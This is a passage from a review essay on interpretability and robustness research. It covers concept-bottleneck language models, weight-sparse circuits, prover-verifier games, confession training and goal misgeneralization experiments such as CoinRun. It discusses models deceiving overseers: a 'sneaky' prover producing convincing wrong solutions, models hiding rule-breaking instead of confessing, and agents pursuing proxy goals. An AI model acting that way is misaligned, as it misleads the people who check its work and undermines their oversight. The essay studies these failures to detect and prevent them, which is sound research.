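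That standard is reasonable for a radiologist who wants a better diagnosis, but less suitable for someone checking whether a system has learned the wrong goal, because that person can't see the leaked information. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make corrections much less effective under distributional shift and may encourage shortcuts, but regards shortcuts as a general problem with deep networks.

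### Concepts in a language model

Language models need far more than 112 concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from Guide Labs. The team extracted tags from millions of documents and reduced them to over 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

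Steerling-8B has a concept layer just before the layer that chooses words, and the concept layer's contributions add up exactly to the score for each possible word. Anyone can therefore see how much each concept contributed, and can strengthen or suppress a concept to change the output. A separate channel carries whatever the named concepts don't cover, which makes their incompleteness easier to see than if that information leaked into the concept values.

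The team compared models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer slightly reduced performance, but this reduction did not grow with scale, and the measures of interpretability improved. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of comparable open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

These are the company's own results, and the exact sum covers only the last step of the calculation. It can show that a concept raised a word's score, but not why the network activated that concept, because most of the network lies below the concept layer. Still, if independent tests confirm that the disadvantage is small and fixed, that would undermine the most common reason for not trying such methods.

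### Networks with few connections

A different approach is to simplify the connections within a model and let people work out the concepts afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI with nearly all the weights set to zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each unit interacts with only a few others. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

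This is a limit rather than a weighted penalty:

$$\text{minimize } L_{\text{task}}(W) \ \text{ subject to } \ \|W\|_0 \le k$$

where $\|W\|_0$ is the number of weights that are not zero. After every update, the training program keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the others to zero. It starts with a fully connected network and tightens the limit gradually. The designers choose the number of connections directly, so they don't have to search for a suitable penalty weight.

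The team trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do it when every other unit was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has appeared, another detects whether it is single or double, and a later part of the network copies the type to the end of the text.

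Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. So the readable model was no more robust, but people who had read it could predict where both kinds would fail. This may be the main benefit of readability for distributional shift, because people can use it to find dangerous situations before the system encounters them.

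Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and the team doubts that they will ever match the most capable systems. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes having to train a new model as a downside that the team accepts for the sake of clean circuits. One way around this is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small translators between their internal states, so that the sparse model helps explain the ordinary one. The early results cover only a couple of simple behaviours. Keeping a model readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights also remains difficult, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

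### How much of a sparse model people can read

Small circuits for 20 chosen tasks may provide little evidence about the rest of the network. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights on ordinary text. They set a weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places.

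They then checked the rule on new text. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss, restoring it only where the rule applies undoes 90% of the increase, and restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply undoes 20%. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.9 and $1 - 0.2$, which is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text.

In a strict version of this test, which repeats the check on ten more pieces of text, 15% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model were interpretable. In the fairest comparison, between two models with the same design and training text, the share was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the ordinary one. Sparsity clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description. The test also shows only when a weight matters, not what it calculates.

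A more serious doubt is whether the model really uses these circuits. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main OpenAI results but presented evidence that the extracted circuits don't match the model's true computations. Freezing most of a network can leave a small part that does the task differently from the whole network. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test of faithfulness is imperfect and that circuit size doesn't capture everything people mean by interpretability. In image recognition, one comparison found that sparse models had about 2.5 times fewer connections per circuit, but sparsity didn't consistently make individual units easier to understand.

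### Rewards for output that people can check

People cannot yet fully read the internals of a large language model, but they can read what it writes. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model only to get the right answer to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when checking them.

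Their remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover earns reward for solutions that the verifier accepts, provided they are correct when it plays the "helpful" role and wrong when it plays the "sneaky" role. The team repeats the training in rounds, so each new verifier learns from wrong solutions that the last one accepted.

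As training went on, people became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although no person took part in the game. This suggests that writing for a weak verifier also makes a solution clearer to people. People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, so the method also produces a model that is good at making wrong answers look right, which developers must keep out of use. The helpful prover gained less accuracy than a model trained only for right answers, a shortfall the team calls a legibility tax. The verifier also learns from problems with known answers, which are scarce in the areas where people most need help checking.

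OpenAI's "confessions" method rewards a model for reporting its own failures. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a version of GPT-5 answer a request and then write a separate account of whether it had followed its instructions. The answer and the confession receive separate rewards, and the confession's reward depends only on its honesty.

Separate rewards matter because a single reward could punish honesty. Suppose a model earns 1 for an answer that secretly breaks a rule, but 0 if it admits this. If a grader catches a false denial 30% of the time, denial earns 0.7 on average and admission earns nothing. With separate rewards, the model keeps the 1 for its answer whatever it confesses, and the second reward favours the truth as long as the grader is more likely to accept a true account than a false one.

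In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it then failed to confess, so it doesn't mean that the model confessed to 95.6% of its failures. Training made confessions only modestly more honest. Confessions also can't cover mistakes that the model doesn't recognize. For example, a robot wouldn't confess to breaking a vase if it didn't recognize that as a mistake.

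### Should developers train on these signals?

The main objection to interpretability terms is that a signal used for training can stop being informative. A forum post about the Guide Labs model *Steerling-8B* raises this objection to the loss that matches the model's internal features to labelled concepts. It suggests the model might look interpretable while the named concepts have no real effect on its decisions.

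Madsen and colleagues have a partial answer. Steerling-8B's concepts are part of the calculation, so people can suppress one and see whether the output changes. This tests whether the concept affects the output, but not whether its label describes all the information it carries, so leakage remains possible.

A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes while working through a problem. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's policy of keeping these traces from automated graders. This prevents the graders from rewarding reasoning that merely looks good, so the traces remain more useful as evidence, but it also means developers can't use the graders to correct bad reasoning directly. Training does reward confessions, so a developer who relies on them needs other evidence, such as reasoning traces kept from graders, to check that they are still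 honest.

There is also a case for carefully using a model's internals in training. Madsen and colleagues argue that the usual tools try to explain a model that nobody trained to be explainable. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a concept in a network's internal states. It can show that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. The bird experiment supports their argument. Probes on an ordinary network got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, while the joint bottleneck model got 3.1% wrong. Keeping the internals out of training avoids making them misleading, but we may not be able to learn much from them.

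The objection also applies more strongly to some terms than to others. A concept loss rewards a network for displaying exactly what people intend to read, so developers who use one would be wise to reserve some concepts, or another method of inspection, for testing only. A limit on the number of connections puts less pressure on what people will later look for, because it doesn't reward the network for displaying any particular concept.

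One proposal for a future AI modelled on the brain keeps the readout separate from the reward. The AI's designers would train about 30,000 small assessors, one for each word in a dictionary, to predict whether the system's current plan relates to that word. The predictions would go only to the programmers, for testing and monitoring. An assessor for "vase" could warn the coffee robot's owner before anything broke, even if the robot's reward had no term for vases. But the assessor would need labelled examples of plans that involve vases, and it might fail on plans unlike those examples.

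## How a learned goal comes apart from the reward

Added terms shape a system through training, so a system can satisfy all of them and still behave badly in a situation that training didn't include. Suppose the coffee robot's owner always stood by the window during training. In a new house, the robot might lose some of its capability, bumping into the furniture and spilling the coffee. Or it might carry the coffee safely past its owner and set it down by the window. In that case it is just as capable as before, but it has learned to bring coffee to the window, which earned the same reward in training as bringing it to the owner.

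Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralization. The system stays capable under distributional shift but pursues a proxy goal. In training, this proxy earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal, but elsewhere the two diverge. A system that keeps pursuing the intended goal under shift has objective robustness.

### Two dimensions of robustness

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of objective robustness to two works from 2019. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Evan Hubinger and others asked how developers could make sure that a system that learns to search for good actions does so according to an objective that matches the training objective. In *2-D Robustness*, Vladimir Mikulik treated robustness as having two dimensions, because a system can stop being capable after a shift, or it can stay capable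 but pursue a different objective. Hubinger introduced the term "objective robustness" in 2020.

Koch and colleagues dropped the assumption that the system searches for actions, and ran what they believe were the first experiments on the failure. Their revised paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), renamed the failure "goal misgeneralization", and later papers mostly use that name.

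They argue that an incapable system can only cause accidents, while a capable one with the wrong objective can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Accidents can be serious too, as in their own example of a self-driving car that fails to brake, but a capable system can do worse. In an experiment described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent that did nothing or moved at random usually earned a reward of 0 or 1, while one that skilfully pursued the wrong goal earned a large negative reward.

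### What counts as a system's goal

Under Koch and colleagues' definition, an agent's objective has failed to generalize if, after a distributional shift, the agent still acts capably but earns little of the training reward $R$ because it appears to optimize a different reward $R'$.

The word "appears" is difficult to define because any behaviour maximizes some reward, such as one that gives a point for doing exactly what the agent does. Koch and colleagues exclude such cases by using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". On this view, a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it will do, whether or not the goal is stored anywhere in the network.

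The 2022 version makes this more precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. On one, the agent is heading for some goal. On the other, it is a mere "device" that reacts to whatever is in front of it. With a list $\mathcal{R}$ of equally likely goals, the probability of the path under the first explanation is

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{R' \in \mathcal{R}} \int_0^1 p_\varepsilon(\tau \mid R')\, d\varepsilon$$

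where $\varepsilon$ is the share of steps on which the agent moves at random. If the path is much more probable under this formula than under a similar average over devices, the system is better described as having a goal. The team applied the method to a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where every accessible square was a possible goal. Somebody has to write the list of goals, which is easy for a grid and very hard for a language model.

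Shah and colleagues offer a definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the system already does well at it. The system is capable of a task if a little further tuning would make it do the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal. They describe their definition of capability as provisional and accept that the same behaviour can be consistent with several goals. For example, a robot that takes coffee to the window may have the goal of taking it to the brightest part of the room.

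### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the right end. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, enough variety that it had to learn to play rather than memorize routes. They then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place.

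The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It sometimes hit the coin by accident. Its behaviour fits the goal "get to the right-hand end" much better than "get the coin", although training had rewarded it only for getting the coin.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and also tested the agent with an invisible coin. The agent's average reward hardly changed, so it probably collected coins only when they happened to be in its way.

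An earlier analysis of another CoinRun agent had found an internal feature that detected coins, and the agent seemed to assign value to them. When Koch and colleagues tested that agent on levels where the coins had been moved, it also ignored the coins. A readable feature can thus falsely reassure people who inspect it only in familiar situations.

The team also trained agents with the coin in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. The more often they did this, the less often the agent ran to the end without the coin in the test. Even 2% cut this failure to roughly a third of its original rate. With 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels, far more than the handful that Young's $1/n$ threshold would require. However, the agents trained with randomly placed coins died or got stuck more often.

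In Shah and colleagues' version, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. So a small number of situations in which the proxy goal and the intended goal call for different behaviour can be enough for the agent to learn the intended goal. But the researchers knew that the coin's position was the problem. A designer who doesn't know which feature matters has to vary many of them, or use a method such as minimax regret that looks for situations where the agent does badly.

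### Mazes, keys and chests

Koch and colleagues found the same failure in a maze where an agent earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved it, the agent still went to the upper right corner.

In both games, the proxy goal was a place and the intended goal was an object. To test a case without a fixed place, the team trained an agent to find a yellow gem at random positions in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it almost always went to the star, which matched the original gem's colour. This would be a mistake only if the designers wanted gems rather than yellow things, and the training reward was the same for both goals.

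The third experiment used a proxy that was useful but imperfect. An agent moved around a maze collecting keys, and it earned a reward each time it used one to open a chest. With $k$ keys and $c$ chests, the most it could open was

$$\min(k, c)$$

Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every extra key was worth a reward. The test reversed the ratio, so half of the keys were useless.

The agent took detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. This reduced its return, because the discount of 0.999 per step makes a chest worth about 10% less after a detour of 100 steps. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

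Koch and colleagues point out that people have a similar problem with food. An appetite for high-calorie food helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but it often leads to obesity where such food is plentiful.

### Bad partners and needless questions

These experiments were designed to produce the failure, but Shah and colleagues describe a case that arose in another team's research. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every time. In training, a partner that knew the order often accompanied the agent. The agent learned to follow its partner and to remember the order if the partner disappeared.

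Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it, losing points at almost every sphere, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could have noticed its mistake, because it could observe its past reward. Ideally it would have followed the partner to the first wrong sphere, seen the penalty and started to explore. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of capability.

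Asking for help can misgeneralize too. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten example conversations about arithmetic. In each example, the user asked for the value of an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as $j + o - 6$, and the model asked for both values before it answered. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but it still asked a question when there were none, such as "What's 6?" when asked to evaluate $6 + 2$.

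The prompt told Gopher to give the answer once it knew all the values. But every example included a question, so the examples fitted "ask at least once, then answer" just as well as "ask for what you need". Gopher picked up this habit from a prompt, not a reward, but a reward for asking could cause the same problem. Trinh and colleagues' training tasks, for example, always had at least three gaps to ask about. A needless question about arithmetic is harmless, but an agent that has learned to ask without learning when a question is needed might also fail to ask when it matters.

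An agent can also cause the shift itself. In one of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent earned points for collecting apples and lost points if monsters caught it. Shields destroyed the monsters but earned nothing. An agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, learned to focus on collecting shields. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, so it got fewer apples. Training on 100-step games fixed this.

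In another gridworld, an agent earned points for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. While the agent was bad at chopping, every improvement increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. If the trees could not grow back from zero, it never recovered. The agent's own progress, rather than any change by a designer, led to situations where chopping faster was no longer the right goal.

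### Why a correct reward is not enough

Goal misgeneralization differs from a badly written reward. An agent that exploits a flawed reward scores well on it, while the CoinRun agent scores badly even though its reward is correctly tied to the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two problems can also occur together. They can be hard to tell apart. Shah and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may explain why InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. But its developers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so the reward may have favoured that advice.

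A correct reward can fail to teach the intended goal because it covers only the situations in training, and many goals may agree there. Shah and colleagues give a small example in which each goal is a set of three numbers. An assistant learns how Alice chooses flights by finding weights for price, number of stops and flying at night that predict her past choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2, as if she liked expensive flights and flying at night. The first three rows below show one of her past choices, and the last two show an invented new one.

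| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Past: price 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Past: price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past: price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New: price 3, non-stop, day | −3 | 3 |
| New: price 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights pick the first flight, which Alice took, and both fit her other past choice in the example. They agree because a non-stop flight was available each time, but only at night, so her dislike of stops explains both choices. When two non-stop flights are available, the assistant books the expensive one at night.

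Nothing in the data favours either set of weights, so the choice between them depends on chance and on the learner's inductive biases, which are its tendencies to settle on some solutions over others. According to Koch and colleagues, a proxy goal is more likely if it is simpler than the intended goal, as "go right" is simpler than "find the coin", or if it provides a reward more often, as keys do compared with chests. It is also more likely if the intended goal is hard to predict without it. They suggest that larger networks may do better in this last case, because they can model the intended goal directly.

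### What a training strategy can guarantee

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues turned this reasoning into a formal result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Let $U$ be the training objective and $\tilde{U}$ a rival goal. Training is ambiguous between them if, in every training situation $\sigma$, they have the same set of best policies:

$$\Pi^*_U(\sigma) = \Pi^*_{\tilde{U}}(\sigma) \quad \text{for every } \sigma \text{ in training}$$

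Suppose also that in some new situation, every policy that is best for $\tilde{U}$ is very bad for $U$. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may then produce an agent that misgeneralizes. They consider an agent that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ everywhere. This agent is also optimal for $U$ in training, so training may produce it, but it does very badly on $U$ in the new situation.

The argument resembles the earlier one about two policies that choose the same actions throughout training, but it concerns capable agents with different goals. It assumes that training may produce any agent that is optimal in all the training situations. The result depends mostly on this assumption, but real training favours some of these agents over others, as the agent that chose colour over shape shows. Friedl and colleagues define the assumption in terms of what developers know, so the result is best read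 as a limit on what developers can guarantee if they don't understand which agents training favours. It doesn't show that misgeneralization will happen, or how often.

They apply the result to honesty. Suppose engineers train a model to judge whether code is correct, and their labels are always right in training. The model may learn to report whether the code is correct, or whether the engineers would think it is. The two reports differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineers to find, which is where a better judge would be useful. If the labels already contain mistakes that the model can learn to predict, then under the paper's assumptions every fully capable agent reports what the engineers would think.

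Shah and colleagues suggest keeping every solution that fits the training data and asking a person when the solutions disagree, but this may make a system too cautious.

### Is this only shortcut learning?

Machine learning researchers have long known that networks rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in training but not elsewhere. The grey patch that the network used to identify digits is one example. A sceptic could say that CoinRun is another example, in a video game, and that describing it in terms of goals makes an ordinary error sound intentional.

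The objection is largely right about the cause. Koch and colleagues accept that models misgeneralize because they learn misleading correlations, and they suggest that existing methods for dealing with these correlations may help. Shah and colleagues go further and count some image classifiers as cases of goal misgeneralization, including one that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. Saying that this classifier has the goal of detecting snow adds very little to saying that it relies on snow.

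For systems that act, the source of an error affects which remedies work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. Improving the first model makes the system safer if that model caused the errors, but if the second model is wrong, the same improvement makes the system better at achieving the wrong goal. A developer who measured only the average error after a distributional shift could not tell which model was wrong.

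This seems a good reason to keep the term for agents, even if the underlying cause is familiar. It doesn't establish how common the failure is outside games. Shah and colleagues say that they built many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples reveal little about its frequency. They propose a more systematic test, which would change features that never varied in training, one at a time, and count how many changes make the system pursue a different goal.

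## Training for the worst case instead of the average

An agent can learn a proxy goal even if its training includes situations that would expose the mistake, as long as those situations are rare. Suppose 1% of the coffee robot's training kitchens have a vase in the way, and the robot gets a reward of 0 instead of 1 whenever it breaks one. A robot that breaks every vase and otherwise makes perfect coffee averages 0.99. Training seldom finds an exactly optimal policy, and if any policy within 2% of the best average reward is good enough, training can produce this robot.

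Minimising average error can also favour the model with the worse failures. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares a model whose error is 0.3 in every setting with one whose error is 0 in half the settings and 0.5 in the rest. The second model's average error is 0.25, so ordinary training selects it.

### The worst group

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all the examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the examples into groups and lowered the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

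$$\min_W\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(W; x, y)\big]$$

Here $W$ stands for the network's parameters, $P_g$ for the examples in group $g$, and $\ell$ for the loss on one example. Minimizing the worst group's average loss also protects against any mixture of the groups, because a mixture's average loss can't be higher than that of its worst group.

In one task, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images where the background usually matched the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, the network classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst. The other two tasks had similar misleading correlations. One was to recognize blond hair in a dataset with few blond men, and the other was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never"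 usually signal a contradiction.

Changing the objective was not enough, because a large network can fit every training example almost perfectly. Its loss is then close to zero in every group, and the worst-group objective has nothing left to improve. The two objectives lead to different networks only if something prevents a perfect fit, so Sagawa and colleagues used a much stronger penalty on the size of the parameters or stopped training early. The table gives test accuracy in the worst group.

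| Task | Ordinary, full training | Worst-group, full training | Ordinary, stopped early | Worst-group, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentences | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With early stopping, the worst-group objective reduced average accuracy by less than three points on each task. The gains were large and the loss small, but somebody had to know about the backgrounds, the blond men and the word "never", and label every training example accordingly. The method protects against changes in how common the known groups are, but offers no protection for a group that nobody listed or one with no training examples.

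### Relationships that hold in every environment

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues tried to find misleading features without specifying them in advance. They imagined two sets of cow photographs from different countries, with 80% of the cows standing on grass in one set and 90% in the other. A network trained on the pooled photographs may learn to look for grass. But the link between cows and grass differs between the sets, which suggests it may not hold elsewhere, whereas the shape of a cow is the same in both.

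Their small numerical example has a cause $X_1$, an answer $Y$ and an effect $X_2$. The cause is random with variance $\sigma^2$, the answer is the cause plus noise of the same variance, and the effect is the answer plus noise of variance 1. One training environment has $\sigma^2 = 10$ and the other has $\sigma^2 = 20$. The best linear prediction from both variables is

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_2$$

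so more than 90% of the weight goes to the effect in either environment. If somebody later fixes $X_2$ at a million, the prediction will be wrong by more than 900,000. A prediction from $X_1$ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both environments and would be unaffected.

Minimizing the error in the worse of the two environments doesn't solve this. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard mathematical conditions, the result is also a solution (strictly, a stationary point) for some weighted average of the environments' errors. Here, minimizing any such average produces a model that puts a large weight on $X_2$.

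Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, instead looks for a representation of the input for which the same final classifier is the best one in every training environment. The practical version adds a penalty to the total error:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big)$$

$R^e(\Phi)$ is the error of predictor $\Phi$ in environment $e$. To calculate the penalty, the training program multiplies the predictions by a number $w$ and measures how quickly the error changes as $w$ moves away from 1. If scaling the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the predictor isn't the best one there and incurs a penalty.

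For a predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ in the example, the slope works out as

$$2\big[\sigma^2\,(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + b^2\big]$$

This is zero at both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ only if $b$ is 0 and $a$ is 0 or 1. With $a = 0$ the model always predicts zero, which is useless, so a heavy penalty leads to $a = 1$, the prediction from the cause alone.

The method depends on training environments in which the misleading relationship varies. If the cheese is always in the same corner, or 80% of the cows stand on grass in every country, the penalty can't distinguish the proxy from the real thing. A low penalty can also be misleading. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that has a tiny penalty because it matches the ideal predictor on nearly all the training data, but it matches one from ordinary training on everything else, including environments far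 from those in training.

### Ordinary training is hard to beat

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for coping with new settings, but had tested them under inconsistent conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight alternatives on seven image datasets. Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all but one domain, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each domain, training 45,900 networks in all.

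Ordinary training averaged 67.0%, compared with 66.0% for IRM, 65.5% for the worst-group method and 67.2% for the best alternative. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing each method's settings, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of them. They attribute ordinary training's strong results partly to a larger network, careful tuning and random changes to the training images, and they acknowledge that some rival methods might also benefit from these.

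One result in the comparison, on a dataset of coloured digits, is more favourable to IRM. Colour predicts the label in this dataset, but the relationship changes between domains, which is the problem IRM was designed for. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using data from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used data from the hidden domain instead, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. So the penalty can work, but the designer may need data from the new setting to find the right weight for it. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) also found an advantage for IRM on coloured digits, with a worst-case risk of about 0.65 for IRM, 0.90 for the worst-group method and 0.95 for ordinary training.

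The other datasets mostly change how images look, not what they mean, so we may learn little about proxies from them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves question whether anyone should expect a network to recognize cartoons after seeing only photographs, since a person who wanted to classify cartoons would collect some.

Results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed. On the dataset of photographs, cartoons and sketches, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% for IRM and 87.3% for the best method, which also changes the network's architecture. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a compromise between the average and the worst case, which takes a chosen share of domains, such as 90%, and minimizes the loss that this share should stay below. This method beat ordinary training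 and most other methods on average, though comparing averages can mislead, according to the same work.

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine inputs such as video and sound. They conclude that specialized methods improve only marginally on ordinary training. That is true for judging sentiment, where the best method scored 66.6% and ordinary training scored 65.6%. It seems too harsh for recognizing actions in unfamiliar kitchens from video and sound, where the best method gained five points, and for diagnosing motor faults, where it gained eight. But the best method on the kitchen task came last on motors, so a designer with a new task wouldn't know which method to choose. Networks trained on the test setting diagnosed nearly every motor fault, compared with 78% for the best method that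 had to generalize.

Gains are larger when the method can use some information about the new setting. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports a 38.9-point improvement over ordinary training on the bird task, using a few unlabelled images from the test setting. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that when the right answer for the same input differs between domains, a system can do better by using information about which domain it is in than by pooling all the data.

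*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and others that large models' apparent success on these tests often comes from having seen similar data in training. Larger models therefore may not have made the question obsolete.

### From loss to regret

Worst-case training works poorly when some situations go badly whatever the system does. If one group of photographs is hopelessly blurred, its loss stays high and training keeps prioritizing it at the expense of the other groups. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a correction that subtracts a baseline from each environment's error. If the baseline is the lowest error achievable there, the remainder is the error the system could have avoided.

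For an agent, this avoidable part is its regret. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, apply it to proxy goals. They call one complete set-up of an environment a level, for example a maze with particular walls, a starting place for a mouse and a piece of cheese. Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ under the intended goal. The regret is the shortfall against the best policy for that level:

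$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

For a distribution of levels $\Lambda$, $V(\pi;\Lambda)$ and $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ are the averages. Minimax expected regret asks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the distribution that makes it largest:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

In practice, an adversary picks levels on which the current agent has high regret, the agent trains on them, and the adversary picks again.

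Suppose the mouse should go to the cheese but has learned to go to the top left corner, and suppose travel time doesn't matter.

| Level | Best possible return | Return of the corner-seeking mouse | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that maximizes regret chooses the levels in the middle row, because they are the only ones where the mouse could have done better. It can do this without being told that the corner is the proxy. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, these levels produce regret, so the adversary keeps presenting them to the mouse.

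An adversary that minimizes the mouse's return gains nothing by choosing the middle row over the bottom one, and the mouse learns nothing on the bottom row. If the adversary can always wall off the cheese, the worst-case return is 0 for every policy, so every policy is optimal by that standard, including one that goes to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested such an adversary in experiments. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even on those ordinary levels.

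### The two theorems

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. A level is distinguishing, by a margin $C$, if some policy that is best for the proxy goal scores more than $C$ below the best possible score on the intended goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the levels in training and a larger share $\beta$ of the levels in use, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

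Their theorem about ordinary training assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training may stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in use and satisfies

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon$$

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{use}}) < \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{use}}) - \beta C$$

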